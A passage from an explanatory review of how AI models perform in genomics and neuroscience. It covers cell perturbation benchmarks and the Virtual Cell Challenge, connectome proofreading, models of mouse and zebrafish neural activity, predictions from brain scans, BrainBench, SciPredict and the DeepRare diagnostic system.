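Critics replied that the usual measures of accuracy can hide real success. Suppose a knockdown changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise shifts every gene by about 0.2. The squared errors of a perfect prediction add up to 1,000 × 0.2², or 40. Predicting no change gives 60. A model that identifies all 20 genes but is off by another 0.15 or so on every gene gets 62.5, which is worse than predicting no change. If the measure counted only the 20 genes that changed, the model's total error would be about 1.3, compared with 20.8 for predicting no change.

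Another common measure, called Pearson delta, correlates the predicted change from control cells with the observed change. Its weakness is that many knockdowns stress cells or slow their growth, changing some of the same genes each time, so the average response correlates well with almost any single response. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that both kinds of measure reward "mode collapse", in which a model predicts nearly the same response for every perturbed gene. To address this, *Systema* compares each response with the average perturbed cell instead of the control.

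In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) checked 13 measures of model performance on 14 datasets. For each measure, they compared an uninformative baseline with a positive control, a stand-in for repeating the experiment. A measure that barely separates the two is little use for judging a model. Squared error and Pearson delta often failed this check, while measures based on rankings or weighted towards the genes that changed did better. On the better measures, deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and linear models.

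This is a good answer to the claim that deep models have learned nothing, but much of the other study still holds. Miller and colleagues say that deep models beat the additive baseline only "in some cases", and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the baseline did better even on the genes that changed most. Also, if a weighted measure mostly ignores genes that didn't change, it barely penalizes a model for wrongly predicting changes in hundreds of them.

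Simple sums are also an incomplete solution because they predict the average of a group of cells, and individual cells may respond quite differently from one another. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports that both GEARS and the additive baseline did poorly when scored on individual cells. The paper's own model, which learns separate factors for background activity and for the response, did substantially better on individual cells and remained competitive on averages.

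### Newer models and larger datasets

Developers have since moved towards training on perturbation experiments. The Arc Institute released a model called State in June 2025. One part of State learned to represent cells from data on 167 million cells, mostly unaltered. A second part learned from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). State predicts changes in a whole set of cells at once, which suits data without before-and-after measurements of the same cell.

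*PerturbDiff* (2026) introduces a rival to State. Its developers say it beat State in nearly all test conditions on two large datasets when predicting which genes change. They also found that simple baselines could do well on one dataset and badly on others. Google DeepMind also claims progress with *CellGemma*, the successor to its cell-trained language model C2S-Scale. The company trained it on 564 million cell states and says it captures nearly 50% more signal than a simple average, which earlier models had trouble beating.

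An average over different genes is a weak baseline, however, if someone has already knocked down the same gene in another type of cell. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) trained models on three cell lines and tested them on K562. The best deep model had a Pearson delta of 0.46, and a linear model had 0.515. Averaging the same knockdown's effects in the other three lines, which a biologist could do in a spreadsheet, did better than both. Its Pearson delta was at least 0.7 for 59% of the genes, though part of that success may come from the shared stress response.

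### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute started a public contest in 2025, hoping to do for cells what the CASP contest did for proteins. The institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after knocking down 300 genes. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute Launches Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025), teams could train on 150 of the genes, test their models on 50 and submit final predictions for the remaining 100.

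The score combined three measures. The first was whether each prediction was closer to the results of its own experiment than to those of the others, the second was whether it identified the right set of changed genes, and the third was the average error across all genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that almost every model had a higher average error than the baseline. Since the rules didn't penalize models for doing worse than the baseline, the leading teams could ignore average error.

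Some teams also discovered that exaggerating their predictions raised their scores. If a model predicts a change of +100, a true change of +1 is 99 away and a true change of −1 is 101 away, so the comparison depends almost entirely on direction rather than size. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some transformations could make random data score higher than the top models. The Arc Institute replied that exaggeration alone was not enough to win, because teams still had to identify the genes that changed.

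More than 300 teams made final submissions. The winner, BioMap Research, found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines. It then combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. A regression model first described in 1970 led for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). The organizers concluded that models had improved at telling perturbations apart but did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure.

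For 2026, the organizers made the task harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received data only from untreated cells in six new cell lines, three for practice and three for the final test, and had to predict how knockdowns would affect those lines. Teams could train on any other data, and six measures replaced the original three.

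The results came out in November. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44. The next six teams scored between about 0.315 and 0.335. Illumina drew on its own Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines, and used statistical methods to decide how much weight to give each past experiment.

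FlowState, a team of two with no laboratory and no pretrained model, came second. One member was a fourth-year pharmacy student in Cyprus, according to Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu*. The team cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The biotechnology company Xaira came third with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it also adjusted the model's output using existing experiments.

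Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already appeared in public knockdown data from K562 cells and 298 in data from two other cell lines. The contest therefore mostly tested how well teams could carry a known response over to a new type of cell. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said the models added little beyond what researchers could learn from measurements in another cell line.

According to DeepTech深科技's account of the organizers' analysis, the ten leading models on the practice data overestimated how similarly different cell lines respond to the same knockdown. Their predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, whereas the measured similarity was 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. That model won despite this error, which suggests that the scoring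 still needs work. Changing only how a team turned its predicted averages into individual cells could also shift its score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

### Data, noise or tests?

Researchers had not settled the dispute by late 2026. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing measures to suit the intended use. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026) notes that the advantages of foundation models are often limited to particular datasets, tasks and measures. Poor tests explain some of the bad results, especially where a plain average beat the models. They don't explain why the additive baseline did so well, or why contestants who could use any method relied so heavily on past experiments.

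The best-supported explanation for the early foundation models' failures is that they learned from the wrong kind of data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model barely improved when it learned from unaltered cells, but improved consistently when it learned from knockdowns in another cell line. An atlas of unaltered cells shows which genes vary together, but does not by itself show how one gene affects another. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training one model several times on the same number of cells, each time replacing more of the unaltered cells with perturbed ones.

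Noise is harder to separate from the other explanations. Cellular Intelligence's researchers tried more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level, and found that performance varied with measurement quality in a regular way. They suggest that better measurements may sometimes help more than additional cells. Noise may also exaggerate the models' apparent failure to distinguish cell lines, because random error makes two measured responses look less alike than they are. If the similarity scores behave like correlations and repeated measurements of one response correlate at 0.7, a measured similarity of 0.55 implies a true similarity of about 0.79, which is within the models' range. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.9, the true similarity is about 0.61, and the models are clearly missing real differences between cell lines.

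*OCCAM* (2026) checks this by randomly dividing the cells from each test perturbation into two halves, A and B, and comparing both the model's prediction and half B with half A. If B matches A much better than the prediction does, the model has missed something that the experiment can reliably detect. If B matches A hardly better than a simple average does, the problem is either noise or the measure. Measuring more cells, or capturing more RNA from each, should then increase B's advantage over the average if the problem is noise, but not if the measure is insensitive to the changes that matter.

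Researchers can test whether too little data is the problem by training a model on growing numbers of genes and cell lines and checking whether its error on new ones keeps falling. *PerturBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that simple models generally improved well with larger datasets. Illumina's win also suggests that covering more cell lines helps, although its team differed from the others in method as well as data. Illumina has released an open-source version of its algorithm, so other researchers could train it on public experiments alone and see how much of its lead disappears.

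## What have models trained on brain data achieved?

Models of brains have a more mixed record than models of cells, which have had trouble beating simple averages. Software now does most of the tracing of neurons through microscope images, and neural networks predict fairly well how a mouse's neurons respond to a film. But neural networks have been little better than simple statistics at predicting people's traits from brain scans. All these systems learn from images or recordings, unlike the language models that researchers test with BrainBench, a benchmark of knowledge about the neuroscience literature.

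### Turning microscope images into a connectome

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. The team cut the preserved tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have made neurons impossible to follow across the gap. Five electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

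Slices fold and crack, so the software first lines them up, using a neural network to estimate how far each point in one slice has shifted relative to the next. It then divides the images into cells, a step called segmentation. A network estimates how likely neighbouring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) are to belong to the same cell, and a program joins pieces wherever the average likelihood is high. Other software finds the synapses and identifies which cell sends signals across each one and which receives them. Bae and colleagues checked the results against 8,611 synapses that people had marked. About 96% of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found about 89% of the real ones.

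Even a very low error rate produces many mistakes, because axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are long. One axon in the mouse tissue is 32.3 millimetres long. Following it in steps of 40 nanometres takes about 800,000 steps, so a program that went wrong once in 10,000 steps would make about 80 mistakes on that axon. Some mistakes leave out part of a neuron, and others join two neurons. People therefore have to inspect the cells and correct the mistakes, which connectome researchers call proofreading.

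### How much work was left for people

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly. The map, called FlyWire, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Proofreading it took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Fly laboratories did much of the early work on the neurons that interested them, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers.

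When proofreaders rechecked 826 of the neurons, the two versions agreed almost perfectly by volume. The map is less complete at the neurons' finest branches. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the brain, but for more than half of them, the receiving side was on a fragment not attached to a proofread neuron. To avoid false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues generally counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, which the images were not sharp enough to show.

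The mouse tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, and its proofreading is much further from complete. By September 2024 the reconstruction had received 1,046,656 corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those axons were still incomplete. An axon typically needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending corrections a week. If the average axon takes one week, finishing the other 83,000 or so separately identified neurons would take over 1,600 person-years. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than this sample, so mapping one will be impractical unless software also does most of the proofreading.

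Automated proofreading is already useful for correcting maps of neurons. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search for pairs of neurons joined by four or more synapses, which are rare in this part of the brain. The uncorrected map contained more than 10,000 such pairs, but NEURD, a program that looks for implausible shapes and branching patterns, attributed about 97% of them to wrongly joined cells. Bae and colleagues report that automated methods of this kind made more than 164,000 corrections across the dataset.

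People have thus moved from tracing neurons to correcting software, as Ben Goertzel forecast in 2011, but both projects still needed human help. Goertzel also correctly told Dambrot that AI would improve by learning from people's judgments. In a project on zebrafish, researchers outlined about 2,000 neurons by hand and used the outlines to train a program that then outlined 71,721.

Mapping is a good task for AI because it has a right answer that people can check by looking. The images contain nearly all the information needed to trace a neuron, and human tracers can supply as many training examples as a project can afford. People can also do this task without AI, but far too slowly. The success of these programs therefore shows that AI can save an enormous amount of labour, but it does not show that AI can detect patterns that people cannot.

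### Predicting what a mouse's neurons will do

A wiring map doesn't show neural activity, so the MICrONS team recorded an estimated 75,909 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, then removed and sliced the tissue. Models can learn from such recordings to predict how each neuron will respond to a video the mouse has not yet seen.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a neural network that predicts the activity of a mouse's neurons from the video shown to the mouse and measurements of its eye position, pupil size and running. The largest part of the network, called the core, converts these inputs into a set of features. Another part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one location in the image. All mice share the same core, but each has its own readout.

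Wang and colleagues trained the network's core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained an entire network from scratch on each new mouse.

They had to allow for the fact that a neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same clip, which not even a perfect model of its response to the video could predict. Their score was

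normalized correlation = (correlation between prediction and response) / (highest correlation a perfect model could reach)

Researchers can estimate the highest correlation a model could reach by showing the same clip several times. They divide the model's correlation by this limit, so a model that reaches 0.42 when the limit is 0.6 scores 0.7.

With the shared core, the median score across neurons passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The advantage also held for kinds of images that no part of the model had trained on, such as flashing dots, moving noise and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the model reached a score of 0.55 with 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse watching ordinary video, while networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour.

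The model's success on dots and stripes is better evidence of learning than a high score on more of the same videos, because a network that had memorized how neurons respond to typical film scenes would not be expected to do well on them. When Wang and colleagues trained their network on the same single-mouse recordings as the best earlier model, it was 25–46% more accurate. Most of the later improvement came from additional data. The parts of the network that track the eyes and the animal's behaviour contributed only 2–3% each.

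A model this accurate can replace some experiments. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, which researchers usually find by showing the animal many patterns. Wang and colleagues showed the patterns to both the model and real mice. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of the best angle typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees. Researchers can also still test new images on the model of the MICrONS mouse, even though the mouse is dead and its cortex has been cut into slices.

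The model's weights also contain some information about anatomy. Its readout has 512 weights for each neuron, which reflect what the neuron responds to. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to from these weights, and it was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Some of that success could have come from depth, because different types lie at different depths and deeper neurons produce noisier recordings. But adding the weights to a classifier that already used each neuron's depth improved its predictions significantly. An accuracy of 32% is too low to replace looking at the cells, but it shows that a neuron's shape and its responses are related.

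A companion study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the network to describe what each neuron responds to, then compared those descriptions with the wiring. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, even after allowing for how close together their fibres ran. Earlier, smaller experiments had already found this tendency, and the new study found it across layers and areas of the visual cortex. A network trained on recordings thus helped to establish a general fact about the brain, although this study's evidence comes from one mouse.

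### Forecasting activity across a whole fish brain

The mouse model can use the video to predict what is about to happen. Forecasting a brain's activity from its own recent past is harder. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) created a public test of this, *ZAPBench*, using a six-day-old zebrafish, which is transparent enough for a microscope to record neurons throughout its brain. They held the fish's head still in a virtual reality setup, showed it nine kinds of visual scene over two hours, and recorded 71,721 neurons about once every 0.9 seconds.

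A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity and must forecast the next 32, or about half a minute. The score is the average error:

error at step h = average over all neurons of |predicted activity − measured activity|

Lueckmann and colleagues calculate this separately for each step ahead and each kind of scene, then average over many starting times. They include two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other looks up which part of a repeating scene the fish is about to see and predicts each neuron's average response to that part in earlier repeats.

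The models beat both baselines in most settings. But when they received only 4 steps of activity and had to forecast 32 steps ahead, just 53 of 120 runs beat the baseline that used earlier repeats. The models did not have this problem when they received 256 steps.

Surprisingly, the models gained little from information about other neurons. Given 256 steps of past activity, a simple network that forecast each neuron from its own past did about as well as more elaborate ones. Another network did best without the neurons' positions as input. The shortage of data probably explains part of this. There are about five billion ordered pairs of neurons in which the first could in principle influence the second, but the recording contains only 7,879 time steps from which to learn which ones do. A connectome of the same fish, which Lueckmann and colleagues are preparing, should help by ruling out most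 of those pairs as direct connections.

Among models given 4 steps of activity, the best one used the three-dimensional video instead of a separate measurement for each neuron. Its lead was largest when predicting one step ahead. On a kind of scene that the researchers had left out of training, it still led at one step ahead but not at later steps.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes forecasting programs, tests them and searches for better versions. One of its programs beat every earlier method on ZAPBench, including the video model, except at forecasting one step ahead. The earlier models had evidently missed some of the predictable activity in the recording.

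Nobody knows how much better forecasts of brain activity could get. Experimenters can show a mouse the same clip ten times to estimate the noise in its responses, but they can't return a fish's brain to an earlier state and watch again. Some of the activity is random because synapses don't release their chemical signals reliably, and some may depend on smells or sounds that nobody recorded. A model can also have a low average error but make unrealistic forecasts, since predicting smooth, moderate activity can reduce its error even when the real activity is jumpy.

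An error score means little without a baseline. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 in predicting the probability that each neuron will fire at the next time step. If those probabilities averaged 0.02, a program that always predicted zero would have an average error of 0.02. The model used different recordings and a different measure of activity from ZAPBench, so the scores aren't comparable. More encouragingly, its predicted average for each neuron closely matched the real one, and its longer forecasts did not collapse into silence or constant firing.

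### Predicting traits from human brain scans

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most large human studies use MRI. A neural network might find combinations of features in the scans that simpler methods miss. *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with up to 8,000 training scans. The researchers checked that their networks worked by also testing them on two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and the other of clothing. Both collections have ten categories, so the researchers sorted the people into ten groups by age and sex.

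| Task | Measure | Linear model | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize handwritten digits | Accuracy | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Recognize types of clothing | Accuracy | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Assign a horizontal slice of a brain scan to one of ten age and sex groups | Accuracy | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Tell a person's sex from a whole-brain scan | Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Predict a person's age from a whole-brain scan | Variance explained | 0.61 | 0.61 |

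The networks were clearly better on the pictures but had no reliable advantage on the scans. The network in the last two rows was a strong choice for the comparison, since its design had won a 2019 contest in analysing brain scans. Schulz and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to predict intelligence test scores, household income and household size.

The researchers tested whether noise could explain the result by adding random errors to a simplified version of the digit data. As the noise increased, the advantage of nonlinear models shrank until linear models did equally well. If the examples of one category lie inside a curve and those of another lie outside it, a nonlinear model can learn the curve. But enough noise scatters the examples so widely that a straight line separates them about as well. Noise could therefore explain the result for brain scans, though the test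 doesn't prove that it does. The scans may instead contain few useful nonlinear patterns, as seems to be the case for the variants in polygenic scores.

The linear model did improve with more people, placing 26.0% in the correct age and sex group after training on 100 scans, 31.8% after 1,000 and about 36.8% after 8,000, with no sign of levelling off. In *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction*, a later study, Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024) projected that predictions of cognition and mental health would improve three- to ninefold if the sample grew from 1,000 people to a million. They described the resulting accuracy as still "worryingly low". A million people is about ten times as many as UK Biobank has scanned.

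The quality of each measurement also matters. If reliability means the correlation between two measurements of the same person, random error weakens a correlation as follows:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of behavioural measure)

Suppose the true correlation between a brain connection and a mental ability is 0.5, and the test of that ability has a reliability of 0.7. With the reliabilities that Marek and colleagues found for brain connections, the measured correlation would be about 0.26 with their shortest scans and 0.37 with their longest. Including more people would make these estimates more precise but would not raise them. A model that pools many connections can average out some of the noise in the scans, but an unreliable test of behaviour would still lower the model's measured accuracy when it is scored.

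Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) show that unreliable tests of behaviour limit predictions from brain scans. They note that researchers usually choose which behaviour to predict because it interests them or the data are available, without considering how reliably it can be measured. Short scans also limit predictions. In *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction*, predictions of cognition and sex from short scans stopped improving after a certain number of people, and the best results required both the most people and the longest scans.

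Differences between scanners create another problem. *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning*, an entry in the 2019 contest, dealt with them by training separate models for separate sites. This can work well in a contest, but it doesn't help a hospital whose scanner was not in the training data. Developers have since trained foundation models on large collections of scans. A fair test of such a model would compare it with a linear model on scans from hospitals that contributed no training data to either.

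### Moving a model from one brain to another

AlphaGenome can make predictions for a new person's DNA without further training, because the letters mean the same thing in everyone. The mouse model needs further training for each new mouse, because it has to learn a location and 512 weights for every neuron, or about five million numbers for 10,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues showed that a shared core makes this fitting much faster, but it still requires recording from each new animal first.

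Their mice were also as similar as experimenters could reasonably make them. They came from the same genetically modified lines, and researchers at one college recorded them with the same kind of microscope while the mice watched videos with their heads held still. A model for several laboratories would have to combine data from different instruments and from animals doing different things. Recordings from a monkey reaching for a target and a mouse watching a film differ in species, brain area and behaviour, so a model trained on one has no obvious way to apply what it learned to the other.

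Several groups have tried to find a common format for brain data. *NLP4Neuro* (2025), which uses language models to predict a zebrafish's tail movements from its neural activity, describes some of these attempts. Models called POYO and POYO+ turn neurons' electrical pulses into tokens, the units that language models process, and researchers have applied them to data from mice, monkeys and people. Neural Data Transformers combine recordings of neural activity with measurements of movement in monkeys and people. Tokens give the data a common format but don't specify what a pulse means, which may be a vertical line in one neuron and an arm movement in another.

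Human brain scans are easier to align, but aligning them loses detail. *Multilayer meta-matching* fits each person's scan to a standard brain and averages the activity within 419 regions, so every participant has the same list of connections between regions. The method starts with models that predict many traits in large datasets, including 67 traits in 36,834 UK Biobank participants, and adapts them to new traits in small datasets. This is a sensible way to help a study that can afford only a few dozen scans. But each region contains many millions of neurons, so averaging removes nearly everything that distinguishes one neuron from another.

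Dorkenwald and colleagues report that FlyWire, a map of one fruit fly's brain, largely agreed with an earlier partial map of another fly's brain, both in the number of neurons of each type and in their strong connections. A type of neuron in one fly therefore has a recognizable counterpart in the next, so a model could learn about that type from many flies at once. The match is poorer in the mushroom body, a structure flies need for learning about smells, where the main neurons vary a great deal between individuals.

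## Do AI systems outperform human experts in these fields?

AI systems have scored higher than neuroscientists, biologists or doctors on several tests, but most of these systems were general-purpose models. Researchers mostly compare models of DNA, cells and brain activity with other programs rather than with human experts.

Some early comparisons used medical exams. *Large language models for neurology*, a review, reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 81.8% of the questions correctly on a Spanish specialist exam and ranked 17th among the 120 neurologists who took it. Real diagnosis seems to be harder. Another review, *From diagnostics to education*, notes that chatbots are not always more accurate than human consultants. Exams also test only existing knowledge, not the ability to anticipate new results, which scientists need.

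### BrainBench

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and language models predict the results of experiments. They took abstracts (short summaries of research papers) published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and prepared an altered version of each, which kept the background and methods but changed the main result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". The altered version had to remain coherent, which sometimes meant changing several words. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered abstracts, and GPT-4 wrote another 100. The test, called BrainBench, is to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing gives a score of 50%.

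Luo and colleagues did not ask the language models for an answer. They calculated the perplexity of each version, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of t tokens, each a word or part of a word,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it))

Suppose a model gives the three words of "stimulation increased activity" the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, and the cube root of that is about 0.34. The perplexity is 1 divided by the cube root, or about 2.9. If "decreased" replaces "increased" and has a probability of 0.05, while the other two probabilities stay the same, the perplexity is about 4.6. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. DNA language models score variants in much the same way.

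The 171 human participants were neuroscience experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, with an average of ten years' experience. Each judged nine pairs and rated their confidence and expertise on every one. On the 200 pairs that neuroscientists had written, the experts were right 63.4% of the time. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts' average. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, the experts' score rose to just 66.2%.

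The gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in scores, because guessing alone scores about 50%. If test-takers guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 63.4% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers, and 81.4% to knowing about 63%.

Both people and models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference between the two perplexities. How difficult a pair was for people correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for a model (0.15), compared with a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another.

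The researchers then further trained Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 3% higher than the original. BrainGPT specializes in neuroscience, but it learned from papers rather than recordings of neurons, so it is not data-native.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

The abstracts were public, so the models could have memorized them. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how much the compression program zlib could shrink it. A text that compresses poorly but has low perplexity, meaning the model predicts it well, has probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Unlike the Gettysburg Address, the BrainBench abstracts did not show this pattern.

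This check seems unable to detect an article that a model has seen only once. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific articles were in the training data, and those articles gave about the same results as articles that were not.

Two other findings are more convincing evidence that the models weren't relying on abstracts they had seen in training. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have circulated online before training. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without any of the test's abstracts, also beat the experts.

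The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences with the changed results, so they must have been using the background and methods too, not just spotting the altered abstracts by their odd wording. Even so, they may not have been reading as a person does. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that language models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concluded that such models are general pattern learners.

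### What BrainBench leaves out

BrainBench tests how well AI systems and human experts can use the published literature. Neither group saw brain scans or recordings, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI can find patterns in measurements that people cannot perceive.

The conditions also favoured the models. Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using outside resources, although a neuroscientist would normally look up earlier studies before predicting a result. They mention no time limit, but volunteers in an online study had little reason to spend an hour on each abstract. The models had already processed much of the relevant literature during training. A fair comparison would have let the neuroscientists use a search engine and given them an afternoon to work.

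Abstracts also make prediction easier than it is in a laboratory. Scientists write them after they know the outcome, so the opening sentences may hint at it. Choosing between two finished results is also much easier than thinking of the right experiment.

Luo and colleagues accept part of this. They write, "Prediction is very important, but not everything", and expect human experts to provide the explanations. They hope future systems will propose several possible results and estimate how likely each is. They also warn that scientists might abandon a study because a model predicts it will fail, even though the prediction could be wrong and the error could expose a gap in the literature.

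Nobody seems to have published BrainBench scores for the leading models of 2026. Such scores would be hard to interpret because the abstracts have been online for about three years, and newer models may well have trained on them. Many commercial systems also do not provide the internal probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

### Predicting results without two options

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the task, using 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025 in 33 subfields of biology, chemistry and physics. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a written description of the result. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right. A separate group of human experts got about 20%.

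The best models scored higher than people on this test, but by a much smaller margin than on BrainBench, and neither group was accurate enough to rely on when planning experiments. The test covers far more than genetics and neuroscience, and newer models may do better.

The experts' one clear advantage was knowing which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts and the models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore sometimes rely on an expert's prediction instead of running an experiment, but it would not know which of the models' predictions to trust.

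This appears to contradict BrainBench, where the models' confidence did track their accuracy. The results probably differ because Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves in words, while Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from perplexity. A model's probabilities may contain information that its written ratings do not. Researchers could check this by calculating the perplexity of each option in SciPredict's multiple-choice questions for models whose probabilities are available.

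The models and the human experts could also receive relevant findings from earlier papers. The models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when human experts chose those findings, but it often fell when the models supplied their own background knowledge.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

A more practical comparison in genetics comes from diagnosing rare diseases, about 80% of which are genetic. Patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that combines a large language model with more than 40 specialized tools and sources of medical knowledge. It converts a doctor's notes into standard terms for symptoms, searches the medical literature and records of similar patients, and runs existing diagnostic programs. The language model then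 drafts a list of possible diseases, looks up each one and rejects those that do not fit. If none fits, the system searches again.

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Each physician had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. Both sides received the same standard symptom terms and could name up to five diseases. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI.

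DeepRare's first choice was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. DeepRare's list included the correct disease in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. The second comparison is less fair because the physicians were told to list fewer diseases when they were highly confident. With 163 cases, chance could move a score by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the size of DeepRare's lead is uncertain.

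Physicians working from a list of symptom terms also could not examine the patient, ask questions or order a test, all of which they normally rely on. DeepRare usually keeps the original notes as well as the terms, because the terms can leave out timing and context.

Neither side had genetic data in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on genetic data separately, using patients whose exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) had been sequenced. The table shows how often the first choice was correct.

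| System and information | Xinhua Hospital, 168 cases | Hunan Children's Hospital, 162 cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, symptoms only | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| DeepRare, symptoms and exome | 69.1% | 63.6% |
| Exomiser, symptoms and exome | 55.9% | 58.0% |

DeepRare includes Exomiser, an established program for finding disease-causing variants. The result therefore shows that adding a language model and a literature search improves Exomiser, but not that DeepRare would beat a clinical geneticist who had Exomiser and the same exome. DeepRare's score also depends heavily on the choice of cases. From symptoms alone, it scored 39.9% on these Xinhua patients and 64.4% on the patients in the contest with physicians.

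Zhao and colleagues call DeepRare the first computer model to outperform physicians at this task. That is doubtful, because *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* made a similar claim for PhenoBrain, an older system that Zhao and colleagues compared with DeepRare.

DeepRare's failures rarely came from factual errors. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which its list omitted the correct disease. In 41% of them, DeepRare had given too much weight to some symptoms and too little to others. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that closely resembled the correct one and could not distinguish the two by symptoms alone. DNA can often distinguish such diseases, which helps explain why the exomes improved DeepRare's results so much.

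### Analysing raw data

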